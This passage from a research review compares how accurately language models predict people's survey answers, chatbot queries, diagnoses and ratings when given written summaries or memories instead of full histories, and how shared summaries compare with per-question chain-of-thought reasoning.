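| An untrained summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A trained summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| A progress note written by a fixed rule and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

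Most of the improvement came from removing old text, and an untrained summary was no better than keeping the last few lines. Training added another nine points. About 90% of the trained summaries recorded which problems the solver had finished, compared with 52% of the untrained ones.

On harder mathematics and logic puzzles, with 32,000 tokens of reasoning, reasoning with trained summaries was more accurate than uninterrupted reasoning in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 7.7 points, though the smallest gains were within the margin of error. On two of the puzzles, untrained summaries lowered accuracy by 3.5 and 11 points, while trained summaries raised it by 4.1 and 0.9. When Cao and Xie trained a summarizer only to stay within its length limit, accuracy on one set of competition problems fell from 55.3% to 48.1%. Training with the full reward raised it to 59.3%.

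The solver had no training in any of these runs, so the comparison with uninterrupted reasoning has the same weakness as the student experiments. A solver trained to work with long contexts might not need the summaries. The advantage of a trained summary writer over an untrained one also depended on how long the solver could work. With the larger solver on mathematics, the advantage shrank from 1.6 points at 32,000 tokens to zero at 128,000, possibly because the solver had enough tokens to work out again what the poorer summaries had left out.

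Some other rewards don't require outcomes either. *SUMONE* uses its reconstruction test as the reward. With the same training data and budget, this worked better than rewarding summaries that another model judged good. That result fits the failures in the phone data, where GPT-5's account of an anxious, withdrawn person was fluent and plausible but led to the wrong score.

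## Can a written profile replace a person's history?

How well a written profile replaces a person's history depends mostly on what the profile was written for. Predictions from general-purpose summaries were usually slightly less accurate than predictions from the full history. Profiles written for a particular kind of prediction often led to more accurate predictions than the full history, but several of these profiles were produced using correct answers or extra training that the full-history prompt did not get.

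### Interviews and surveys

A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, based on what that person has said before. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of a summary for this purpose. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, producing transcripts that averaged 6,491 words. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 uses each transcript to predict that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers also had a language model turn each transcript into bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the person's own wording.

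| What the model received | Survey answers predicted | Correlation with personality scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full interview | 69.4% | 0.83 |
| Bullet-point summary | 68.7% | 0.82 |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 0.80 |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.73 |

Always choosing the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, and people repeated their own answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Predictions from the full interview are 10.1 points more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. Predictions from the summary keep 9.4 of those points, or 93%, while predictions from a random fifth of the interview keep only 77%. With roughly 158,000 predictions for each method, the 0.7-point loss is probably real, but it is small.

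So little may have been lost because a summary can keep the facts from which the model infers answers. The interviews contain the answer to only about one survey question in ten, but they give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, a summary of the facts would usually include that, and the model can infer that this person probably has no supervisor at work.

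A plain summary did worse than the full text on another dataset. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected about 500 survey answers from each of 2,058 people and tested several ways of giving those answers to GPT-4.1-mini. The model was right 71.7% of the time with the full text and 68.0% with a summary. Adding the summary to a structured version of the full answers lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 67.9%. If the summary's only fault had been missing details, it should not have lowered accuracy when the model also had the full answers. The summary may have contained misleading statements, or the model may have relied on it too much.

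On some questions, comparing a summary with the full history means little because the history itself barely improves predictions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave models the complete data from the same panel and measured how close their answers came to people's answers in new studies. Models scored 0.748 with the complete data and 0.746 with demographics alone, while random answers scored 0.629. A summary listing only a person's age, education and similar facts would therefore have done about as well as the full history. Park and colleagues similarly found that, in economic games with real money, neither interviews nor surveys made predictions more accurate than demographics did.

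### Profiles written for a purpose

Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, replaced the general summary with a three-part profile covering the person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value, including attitudes to money and risk. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the profiles from the *Twin-2K-500* transcripts, and two newer small models predicted the answers of 100 people. Using the profile instead of the full transcript raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 1.19 points with GPT-5.4-mini.

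The researchers then tested what produced the gain. The three-part profile beat ordinary prose profiles of the same length from the same writer by 1.05 points on nano, but its 0.57-point advantage on mini was not statistically significant. Deleting the headings made no detectable difference, and neither did letting the writer draw bolder inferences. Adding the part on values made the most difference, so the profile's content seems to matter more than its layout.

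That part raised accuracy by 3.4 points for nano and 2.6 for mini on predicting whether a person would buy a product at a given price. But it lowered accuracy by 7.4 and 11.4 points on two questions about sunk costs, which test whether people continue with something because they have already paid for it. The 40 purchase questions strongly affect the overall result because they make up a third of the 120 scored items. When the researchers gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, only mini's gain over the full transcript remained significant.

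The profile's writer also had a hint about the test questions, though it did not see them. The instructions for the part on decision-making list many of the biases in the test, such as framing, anchoring and sunk costs, and tell the writer to say how susceptible the person is to them.

A companion study, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026), went further and fitted the profile to the purchase questions alone. A language model read the product descriptions and proposed six traits that might affect a purchase. The researchers then checked, on 20 people and 20 products, whether evidence about each trait made GPT-5.4-nano's predictions more accurate. They kept two traits, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands. The final profile uses only seven of a person's survey answers, and a written rule specifies when the model should take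 each trait into account.

The test used 30 other people and 20 other products, and each person had answered twice. Accuracy rose from 57.3% with the full transcript to 62.3% with the profile on the first set of answers, and from 55.8% to 62.6% on the second. The three other models that read the full transcript, including the larger GPT-5.4, were not detectably better than nano with the profile. However, the profile and the rule had been selected using 400 known purchase decisions, while the full-transcript prompt had not. The rule could account for part of the gain, and a direct prompt could include a similar rule.

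### Conversations with a chatbot

A history of conversations is harder to use than a survey, because most of the text has nothing to do with the person. In *OnePred*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a user would ask a chatbot next. After each exchange, their model reads its old memory and the new exchange, and writes a new memory of at most 500 tokens, along with three guesses at the next query. The memory therefore replaces only the conversation before the latest exchange.

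The researchers used private logs from a commercial chatbot and two public collections, WildChat and ShareChat. They kept only conversations in which the next query was reasonably predictable. Three language models rated how well each guess matched the real query, from irrelevant to the same intent. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Each table cell lists the score with the full history first, then the score with the memory.

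| Model | Private logs | WildChat | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained | 40.8 / 44.2 | 48.8 / 50.7 | 46.3 / 48.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 31.4 / 33.5 | 38.2 / 39.6 | 35.7 / 37.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 40.8 / 42.2 | 44.4 / 46.0 | 42.2 / 43.8 |

The memory scored highest in all nine cells, and human raters gave the same ranking each time. For Gemini on the private logs, the full history was no better than the latest exchange alone (40.8 against 41.2), but the memory was about three points better than either. So the earlier conversation contained useful information, but Gemini used it only after condensing it.

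An ordinary summary did not have this effect. On WildChat, Gemini scored 47.4 when it first summarized the whole conversation and then predicted from the summary, 1.4 points below its score with the full history. The model and the conversations were the same, so the difference between the summary and the memory must come from the memory's instructions and step-by-step updates. The memory also scored below the full history, at 47.8, when it was limited to 100 tokens, and raising the limit above 500 tokens brought no further gain.

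Qwen first learned by reinforcement learning, over 500 steps, to predict the next query from the full history. The full-history model received only this training, while the memory model received another 200 steps in which it learned to predict the query through the memory. Without those extra steps, the memory model scored 43.8 on WildChat, about half a point below the trained full-history model. Its 1.7-point lead with them therefore depends on the additional training.

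The memory's lead grew from 1.4 points in conversations of two to five exchanges to 3.7 points in those of ten or more. Training may also explain part of this increase. Chen and colleagues limited prompts in the first stage to 8,192 tokens, which a full history on WildChat typically exceeds at about eight exchanges, so the full-history model may have been trained on few of the longest conversations.

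The full history did better than the memory on one kind of query, where the user moved to a different but related topic, by 3.3 points on the easier cases and 1.8 on the harder ones. These queries often refer to a detail from much earlier, which the memory may have dropped because it seemed unimportant at the time.

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, offer a more even comparison of trained models. They generated conversations for 1,000 invented users who reveal their preferences indirectly, for instance by asking for help with an email that mentions a favorite food. A model must then give the reply that suits this user. One copy of Qwen3-4B learned to answer from the full 32,000 tokens. Another learned to read the conversations in chunks and keep a memory of at most 2,048 tokens:

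M_i = f(C_i, M_{i−1})

Here C_i is the current chunk and M_{i−1} is the memory so far. The model writes the memory without access to the question that will follow. Both copies were trained on the same data for about 500 steps.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, full history | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |

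The memory model's 1.4-point lead in multiple choice could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about one point for a benchmark of 5,000 questions. Its 4.7-point lead on open-ended replies is less likely to be. As with *TimeSRL*, most of the improvement comes from the training, and the memory model writes more text in each training attempt.

Testing on invented users may make the memory look better than it would with real users. Every question in the benchmark depends on a preference that the data's creators wrote into the conversations, so a memory that lists preferences is almost sure to be relevant. Real users also ask about things that no list of preferences covers.

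### Patients, weather and share prices

The largest gains come from Lu, Tamo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-RNN*. The name refers to recurrent neural networks, which carry a set of numbers from one step of a sequence to the next. Here a written memory takes the place of the numbers. In the medical task, the model works through a patient's hospital visits in order:

1. It predicts the diagnoses for the current visit from the data of that visit and the memory.
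2. It compares its prediction with the true diagnoses and notes what it missed and why.
3. It rewrites the memory, in at most 200 words, to include the correction.

The model predicted that one leukemia patient was in remission when the disease had returned. The new memory contained an instruction to give active disease priority over remission. The method requires no training because it doesn't change the model itself.

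Lu and colleagues tested ten open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters on records from MIMIC-IV. These are averages over the ten:

| What the model received besides the current visit | Main diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.8% |
| All earlier visits in full | 36.7% |
| A summary of each earlier visit | 43.4% |
| A memory revised after each error | 51.7% |

All ten models also predicted the weather and the closing level of the S&P 500 share index more accurately with the revised memory than with the full history.

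The third row is more useful than the fourth for judging whether summarizing reduces accuracy, because the summaries and the full visits went into the same prompt and neither came with comments on past errors. The summaries raised accuracy for every model, by 6.7 points on average. The other 8.3 points came from the revised memory, which drew on those comments. The full-history prompt listed the true diagnoses from earlier visits, but not the model's own wrong predictions or any advice on how to avoid them.

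The advantage disappeared in a further test with Llama-3.1-8B, where the model had no true answers to learn from and another language model criticized the predictions instead.

| Task | No history | Full history | Memory with true answers | Memory with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis | 28.0% | 35.0% | 55.2% | 30.8% |
| Weather | 70.6% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 72.0% |
| Share index (MAE) | 1.499 | 1.440 | 1.287 | 1.545 |

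Lu and colleagues write that the version with a critic still clearly beats the model without any history, but it was slightly worse for the share index. The version with true answers is realistic for a hospital, which usually knows the diagnosis from a previous visit by the time of the next one. But the result depends on feedback, which most other summaries in this field lack.

The test is also small. All the published accuracies for the diagnosis and weather tasks are multiples of 1/143, which suggests that each rests on 143 predictions. If so, the method got six fewer diagnoses right with a critic (44 instead of 50), a difference well within chance. With true answers it got 29 more right, which is too many to dismiss as chance. The researchers also selected patients with 5 to 20 visits and, where possible, kept only a run of visits for similar medical problems. A patient whose problems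 change from visit to visit would be harder to summarize.

The clinical gains found by Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues and by He and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. However, the predictor in the first study also saw coded data, and the summary writer in the second knew the question.

### Ratings and recommendations

Recommendation systems often use a two-step pipeline, which Ramos and colleagues proposed in 2024. A language model reads a customer's reviews and writes a profile of the customer's tastes, such as a liking for slow, character-driven dramas. A second model, fine-tuned on known ratings, then uses the profile and the name of a film or hotel to predict a rating from 1 to 5.

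When Mamie and van den Bergh rebuilt this system, its accuracy was close to that of standard methods. For Amazon films, its mean absolute error was 0.687, compared with 0.686 for matrix factorization, which describes each customer and product by a list of numbers. Predicting from a product's popularity alone gave an error of 0.962. For TripAdvisor hotels, the system's error was 0.618, compared with 0.599 for matrix factorization.

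The comparison in which profiles did 0.021 worse than raw reviews is less informative than it looks. The "review history" contained at most five reviews, which can easily exceed the 300 tokens that the model could read in total. If the program cut off the end of the prompt, as such programs do by default, it would sometimes have removed the film's title. Errors in this comparison were also about 0.1 higher than in the main runs, even for the same combination of profile and title. That unexplained difference is about five times as large as the gap between profiles and reviews.

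The predictor also barely matches customers to products. Mamie and van den Bergh had it rate 24 films for 25 profiles. The profile accounted for 48.5% of the variation in ratings and the film for 35.5%. Only 16.1% came from the combination of the two, which would reflect a customer's taste. The model mainly learned from the profile how generously a customer rates films.

Two other tests support this. In the first, the researchers altered the model's internal activity so that a simple classifier reading it labelled the customer a lover of crime films instead of romance. The predicted ratings of crime films hardly changed, moving from 3.999 to 3.984. In the second, they asked the system to find the one film a customer had reviewed among 99 others. On average it placed that film at the 51st percentile, no better than chance, while a ranking by popularity placed it at the 70th and a method trained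 to rank films placed it at the 81st.

A profile can easily replace a history if the predictor needs either one only to estimate how generously the customer rates on average. The similar errors are therefore weak evidence of how well the profiles preserve taste.

In *Effectiveness of LLMs in Temporal User Profiling for Recommendation* (Sabouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote one profile of a customer's recent interests and another of lasting ones, and a small network turned both into numbers and combined them. On films, the top 20 suggestions included 2.23% of the products that customers went on to choose when the system used two profiles, 1.78% when it used a single general profile, and 1.99% when it averaged numerical descriptions of the customer's past products. On video games, where customers had fewer past purchases, a version that separated recent from older interests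 without any text did better than the two written profiles on three of the four measures. The study did not test the same model with the full history, so it does not measure the accuracy gap, but it shows that merging old and new tastes into one text can reduce accuracy.

### When does a written text do better than the history?

The table lists the accuracy gaps. Positive gaps favor the full history, except for film ratings, where the score is an error.

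| Prediction and study | Written text | Full history | Text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, Lu and colleagues | Memory with a critic, one model | 35.0% | 30.8% | 4.2 |
| Survey answers, *Twin-2K-500* | General summary | 71.7% | 68.0% | 3.7 |
| Next query, Chen and colleagues | General summary | 48.8 | 47.4 | 1.4 |
| Survey answers, Park and colleagues | General summary | 69.4% | 68.7% | 0.7 |
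| Survey answers, Ye and colleagues | Three-part profile | – | – | −1.2 to −1.3 |
| Suitable reply, Jiang and colleagues | Trained memory | 53.8% | 55.2% | −1.4 |
| Next query, Chen and colleagues | Trained memory | 42.4 | 44.0 | −1.6 |
| Next query, Chen and colleagues | Untrained memory, Gemini | 45.3 | 47.9 | −2.6 |
| Purchases, Deng and colleagues | Fitted profile and rule | 57.3%, 55.8% | 62.3%, 62.6% | −5.0, −6.8 |
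| Diagnosis, Lu and colleagues | Summary of each visit | 36.7% | 43.4% | −6.7 |
| Diagnosis, Lu and colleagues | Memory with true answers | 36.7% | 51.7% | −15.0 |
| Film ratings (MAE), Mamie and van den Bergh | Customer profile | 0.763 | 0.784 | −0.021 |

Predictions became less accurate with all three general summaries, but more accurate with most of the texts written for a known kind of prediction. The summaries of hospital visits also improved accuracy, although they weren't written for a particular kind of prediction. A summary meant for questions that nobody has thought of yet is more like the general summaries, so it may not produce the gains shown lower in the table.

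Long and noisy histories probably favor a written summary, but length alone isn't enough. In *OnePred*, the memory's lead grew as the conversation got longer. But in *PersonaMem-v2*, untrained models were no more accurate when the researchers cut the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens by removing irrelevant conversations. Those models struggled to interpret indirect hints, and a summary helps with that only if its writer can interpret them.

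The evidence on stable traits is indirect. Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found that simulated respondents do best on questions where people's answers vary little, and worst on subjective questions and rare answers. Models in *PersonaMem-v2* were right about fixed preferences 40% of the time and about changing ones 35%. These results show that stable traits are easier to predict, but they don't show that a summary of those traits works better than the history. In the one direct comparison, on personality, the interview summary was almost as good as the full interview.

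In *OnePred*, training raised Qwen's average score by 7.3 points with the full history and by 7.0 points with the memory. This narrowed the memory's lead from 1.9 points to 1.6.

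## Is one shared summary as good as reasoning about each question?

The student experiments can't settle this, because no model in their main comparison reasoned about each question in writing. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) tested both methods on survey data. Models that were given a person's earlier answers and reasoned about each question scored 0.8 to 9.9 percentage points higher than models that answered immediately from a written summary of those answers. The format of the prompts may explain much of that difference.

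Berthon and van der Schaar claim that a shared summary has an advantage besides readability, because it replaces "isolated per-question reasoning" with a "global student model". Every prediction then uses the same description of what the student can and can't do. If the model instead works from scratch on each question, it might account for the student's trouble with 7s on one question and miss it on the next.

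Berthon and van der Schaar's experiments did not test this claim. In the main comparison, they prompted for an immediate answer without chain of thought and ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning effort, so direct prompting, though isolated, involved little or no reasoning. They allowed written reasoning in the runs that varied the amount of student data, but those runs compared the bottleneck with trained networks, not with direct prompting.

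In the main comparison, the bottleneck also allowed for writing before any prediction, while direct prompting produced only one word per question. Dividing the summary's token limit among the four test questions would have given direct prompting 32 tokens of reasoning per question for the simulated students and 128 for the real ones. Nobody knows whether this would have made direct prompting more accurate, and written reasoning lowers accuracy in some tasks.

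### Timing and visibility

Unlike in chain of thought, the writer of a shared summary doesn't yet know the question, and the model that answers can't see the record. A system can have either of these properties without the other.

| | The answering model sees the record and the text | The answering model sees only the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer doesn't know the question** | Summary added to the full record | Shared summary, user memory, background text rewritten in advance |
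| **Writer knows the question** | Chain of thought | Summary for one question, explanation or reasoning steps alone, retrieved sentences |

Direct prompting has no place in the table because it involves no intermediate text.

Hiding the record from the model that makes the prediction can lose information, and knowing the question helps the writer choose what to include. Comparing a shared summary with chain of thought changes both whether the model sees the record and whether the writer knows the question, so the experiment can't show which one caused a difference in accuracy.

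Giving a model the record along with a shorter text doesn't always help. In both *Twin-2K-500* and Guo and Guo's permission task, models did worse with the two together than with one of them alone.

### One mistake or five

The claim about a global model mainly concerns consistency, which average accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose student 1585 faces five new multiplications by 7, and a model has a 0.3 probability of missing the student's misconception each time it works through the record. The model predicts all five answers correctly if it detects the misconception and gets all five wrong if it doesn't.

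With a shared summary, the encoder works through the record once. With per-question reasoning, the model does so five times, and for simplicity these attempts are independent. The expected number of errors is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 in both cases, so both methods are 70% accurate. But the errors fall very differently:

| Wrong predictions out of five | Shared summary | Independent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
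| 0 | 70% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 0% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 30% | 0.2% |

All five predictions fail together with probability 0.3 under the shared summary, but only 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, under independent reasoning.

Which pattern is better depends on the purpose. The five predictions always agree under the shared summary, but only 17% of the time under independent reasoning. A teacher who wants to know whether the student has trouble with 7s could go by the majority of the five predictions, which is right 84% of the time with independent reasoning and 70% with the summary. Taking the majority across three independent summaries would recover part of the difference by reducing the chance of missing the misconception from 30% to about 22%.

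In practice the attempts would not be independent, because the same model reads the same record each time. If the record contains only one multiplication by 7, every attempt is likely to miss the pattern, and reasoning about each question separately would fail on all five questions almost as often as the summary would.

The student experiments don't show how large the difference is. Only about 5% of the simulated questions are multiplications by 7, so a student would be asked two or more of them among four test questions about 1% of the time. A better test would give each student a block of questions about one misconception and count how often each method mispredicts every answer in the block.

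### Summaries and retrieval for chatbot users

*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) compares a text written before the question with one selected after it. The comparison uses PersonaMem-v2, the dataset of invented users' conversations on which Jiang and colleagues trained their memory model. In each of 180 questions, the model sees a user's request and has to pick which of four replies suits that user. The conversation histories average about 157,000 characters.

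For the summary, GPT-5.6-terra read the whole history without seeing the request and wrote about 8,000 characters on the user's preferences, background and concerns. For retrieval, a program split the history into sentences and ranked them by similarity to the request. It kept the top sentences, up to the same length as the summary, and put them back in their original order. A third text, which Hayashi and Shin call "evidence only", contained just the snippet that the benchmark's creators had marked as revealing the relevant preference.

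| What the model received | Share of the history | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Full history | 100% | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| First half of the history | 49.6% | 36.1% | 48.3% |
| Short summary | 1.3% | 36.7% | 41.7% |
| Longer summary | 5.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Short retrieved text | 1.2% | 37.2% | 46.7% |
| Longer retrieved text | 4.7% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
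| Evidence only | 1.1% | 58.9% | 70.0% |

The longer summary lowered Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy by 4.4 points but did not lower GPT-5.6-terra's. Retrieval, which gave the model text that depended on the question, lowered GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy by 2.8 points but did not lower Claude Opus 5.5's. So retrieval did better than the longer summary with Claude and worse with GPT, and neither difference was statistically significant.

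The evidence-only result shows how much knowing the question could help. With both models, a perfect selection of about 1% of the history beat the full history by 15.6 points. Even with the larger allowance, the retrieval program found at least one sentence of the relevant evidence for only 61% of the questions, because a request often shares few words with the relevant remark.

One example shows what a summary can lose when its writer doesn't know the question. A user asked how to treat early signs of aging in the skin. Much earlier, the user had mentioned preferring modern formulations to traditional remedies. Retrieval found that sentence, but the summary concentrated on the user's interest in art and left the preference out. Both models chose the right reply when given the retrieved text and a wrong one when given the summary.

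The results for three of the six types of preference follow the same pattern. Each cell gives GPT-5.6-terra first and Claude Opus 5.5 second.

| Type of preference | Full history | Longer summary | Longer retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the user's typical profile | 46.7%, 53.3% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 53.3%, 56.7% |
| Departs from that profile | 46.7%, 56.7% | 36.7%, 33.3% | 50.0%, 50.0% |
| User asked the assistant to forget it | 73.3%, 90.0% | 40.0%, 56.7% | 56.7%, 73.3% |

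The summary did better than the full history when a preference fitted the rest of the profile, and worse when the preference was an exception. The arithmetic summaries had a similar weakness with misconceptions.

The summary reduced accuracy most for requests to forget a preference. Both models were 33.3 percentage points less accurate with the summary than with the full history, and no more accurate than with no history (46.7% and 56.7%). Hayashi and Shin suggest that the summary keeps the preference but drops the later request to forget it, though they did not test this. Guo and Guo's model had similar trouble tracking changing permissions.

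The statistics allow only cautious conclusions. Each type has 30 questions, so the 33-point drop amounts to ten questions, and Hayashi and Shin examined the types only after seeing the main results. They ran each condition once, did not correct for multiple comparisons and set no margin in advance for treating two methods as equal. With the longer summary, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from a 13.3-point loss to a 3.9-point gain, but its 12.8-point loss with the short summary is statistically significant.

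The experiment also doesn't test much of the claim about a global model. Retrieval copies sentences while a summary rewrites them, so the two differ in more than whether the question is known. Each user has only one question, so the experiment can't measure consistency. The models were instructed to reply with a single letter, so it didn't test written reasoning about each question.

### Reasoning before the questions arrive

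Besides summarizing, a writer that doesn't know the question can guess what someone might ask and work out useful results in advance. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sleep-time Compute* by splitting mathematics problems into a background text and a question. A model first read only the background, drew inferences from it and rewrote it up to ten times. It then received the question with the rewritten text in place of the original.

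When models could do only a little reasoning at question time, they answered much better with the rewritten text. On school-level problems and on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, they reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens at question time. Doing more work in advance raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems, with a similar number of tokens at question time. OpenAI's o1, however, gained little.

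With a large reasoning budget, models instead did slightly better on the school problems with the original text. Lin and colleagues suspect that the rewritten text contained irrelevant results that distracted the models. They found the same pattern in a programming task, where an agent had to find the files to change to add a feature. Preparation helped when the agent could take only a few steps, but working from the original material was better when it could take many.

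These results suggest reasoning about each question separately when accuracy matters most, and preparing in advance when speed or cost matters more. However, the rewritten texts had no length limit comparable to a 128-token summary, and the backgrounds were often only a few sentences long. The experiment therefore shows what reasoning in advance can do, but provides little evidence of how much a short summary of a long record would lose.

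Preparation takes less computation per question when several questions share it. Lin and colleagues generated about ten extra questions for each school problem and gave tokens written while someone waits ten times the weight of tokens written in advance. With ten questions per background text, the average weighted token count per question was up to 2.5 times lower than in a single-question baseline.

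The saving depends heavily on that price ratio. Suppose preparation takes 6,000 tokens and reduces the reasoning for each question from 500 tokens to 100. These numbers are invented. For k questions, the average cost per question is

6,000/k + 10 × 100

compared with 10 × 500 = 5,000 without preparation. At ten questions the cost is 1,600, less than a third. If all tokens cost the same, it is 6,000/10 + 100 = 700 against 500, and preparation pays off only after 15 questions.

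Preparation also helped more when the question was easy to predict from the background. Lin and colleagues measured predictability by the probability a language model assigned to the question after reading the background text. One of the most predictable questions follows a description of a grape field, its yield and a yearly harvest, and asks how many grapes the owner can harvest in two years. One of the least predictable asks how much time two walkers have left and adds that they have already wasted 48 minutes getting coffee, a detail that preparation could not have taken into account because it appears only in the question.

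The shared summary's advantage over ordinary reasoning grew steadily as questions became more predictable, at least with the smallest budget, the only one tested. Predictable questions were also simpler, which may explain part of the trend. Still, the trend suggests that a shared summary should work better for a student who will get further arithmetic questions than for a chatbot user who might ask about anything.

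### When does written reasoning beat a direct answer?

Adding per-question reasoning to the student experiments would not necessarily make direct prompting more accurate. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it. In their own tests, up to 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where either the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

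Chain of thought helped models mainly with carrying out calculations, and less with planning them. Predicting a simulated student's answer takes some calculation, such as checking whether 3 − 9 is negative. But the hard part is inferring the student's rules from 50 examples, and later studies found that chain of thought can make this kind of inference worse.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave 16 models a few pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden rule, then asked for the output for a new input. Across nine datasets, direct answers were right 5.1 points more often than answers after chain of thought. On the two datasets where they varied the number of examples, the gap widened as the number grew from 3 to 15. If that trend continued, chain of thought would trail direct answering by even more with a record of 50 answers.

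The researchers then looked for the reason that accuracy fell when models reasoned before answering. In one test, the models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down to one before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer, so part of the loss comes from having any text between the examples and the answer. Moving a model's reasoning before the examples improved accuracy a good deal, but not to the level of direct answers. The rest of the loss seems to come from the reasoning itself, because the models were worse at finding a rule than at applying one they were given.

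Models trained to reason at length did not clearly solve the problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% after long reasoning, compared with 26.5% for direct answers from DeepSeek-V3 and 28.4% from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two smaller reasoning models scored 13.5% and 18.7%. The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as many tokens. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be much better at finding rules.

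Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with clinical text. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, they tested 95 models on 87 tasks with health records and other medical texts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 of the models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6, while weaker models lost more. Losses were larger when the reasoning was long and smaller when it mentioned more of the medical concepts in the record.

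This is weaker evidence about prediction than it appears, because many of the tasks involve extracting or classifying what a text already contains, and some scores measure overlap with a reference answer. Even without being told to, DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, so reasoning itself can't explain its drop in performance.

Two studies from 2026 found that reasoning had mixed effects in newer models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on questions about what other people know, believe or intend. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, worse in every pairing on another, and worse in most comparisons on a third. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual letters, turning on Qwen3.6-27B's thinking mode lowered its score from 0.899 to 0.819 when the prompt included one example.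 Turning on thinking mode made no real difference for Gemma4-31B.

Per-question reasoning could be better or worse than the direct prompting that Berthon and van der Schaar used. A strong reasoning model with room to reason at length might test many possible misconceptions against the 50 answers. A weaker one might settle on a wrong rule and change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

### When the reasoning is all the model sees

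Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that a model would probably be less accurate if it could no longer see the examples. On MiniSCAN, where the task is to translate phrases into an artificial language, the models both found the correct rule and applied it successfully in only 5.3% of cases, but with chain of thought they gave the right answer 16.7% of the time. So at least two-thirds of the right answers must have come from something other than the written rule. Zheng and colleagues attribute these answers to patterns that the models picked up from the examples without stating them.

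A decoder in a bottleneck has no such fallback when the text contains a wrong rule. This would be a disadvantage of the bottleneck even if its encoder found rules as well as a model that can see the record while it reasons.

A text written for one question can avoid much of this loss of accuracy because, unlike a shared summary, it can contain the answer, as explanations often did in the early experiments with sentence pairs. The decoder's accuracy then depends almost entirely on whether the writer of the explanation was right. That may be why Viteri and colleagues' models lost little accuracy on average when they saw only the reasoning steps.

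### A survey experiment with all four combinations

Kinzinger and Hartmann used language models to predict 183 answers from each of 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, based on up to 766 of that person's other answers. They gave the models either the raw questions and answers, laid out as a dialogue, or a dense written summary of them. With each format, the models either answered at once or reasoned first.

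Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the prediction scores 0.833. The second number in each cell is the correlation between predicted and true answers across people, which measures how well the model predicts who will score higher than whom.

| Model | Summary, direct answer | Summary, reasoning | Raw answers, direct answer | Raw answers, reasoning |
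|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 75.9%, 0.49 | 74.3%, 0.58 | 76.2%, 0.50 | 76.7%, 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 72.5%, 0.45 | 70.3%, 0.53 | 77.3%, 0.49 | 78.8%, 0.50 |
| Ministral 3 | 65.7%, 0.48 | 67.8%, 0.51 | 75.5%, 0.47 | 75.6%, 0.49 |

The raw answers gave higher accuracy in all six comparisons. The gap was 0.3 to 9.8 points when the models answered directly and 2.4 to 8.5 when they reasoned first. Reasoning changed accuracy by at most about two points in either direction, but it raised the correlation every time.

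Gemma 4 gives the cleanest comparison, because Kinzinger and Hartmann used the same model with and without an instruction to reason, whereas they used separately trained versions of Qwen 3 and Ministral 3. Gemma was 6.3 points more accurate when it reasoned from the raw answers than when it answered directly from the summary. Most of that gain came from the raw answers, which improved accuracy by 4.8 points without any reasoning.

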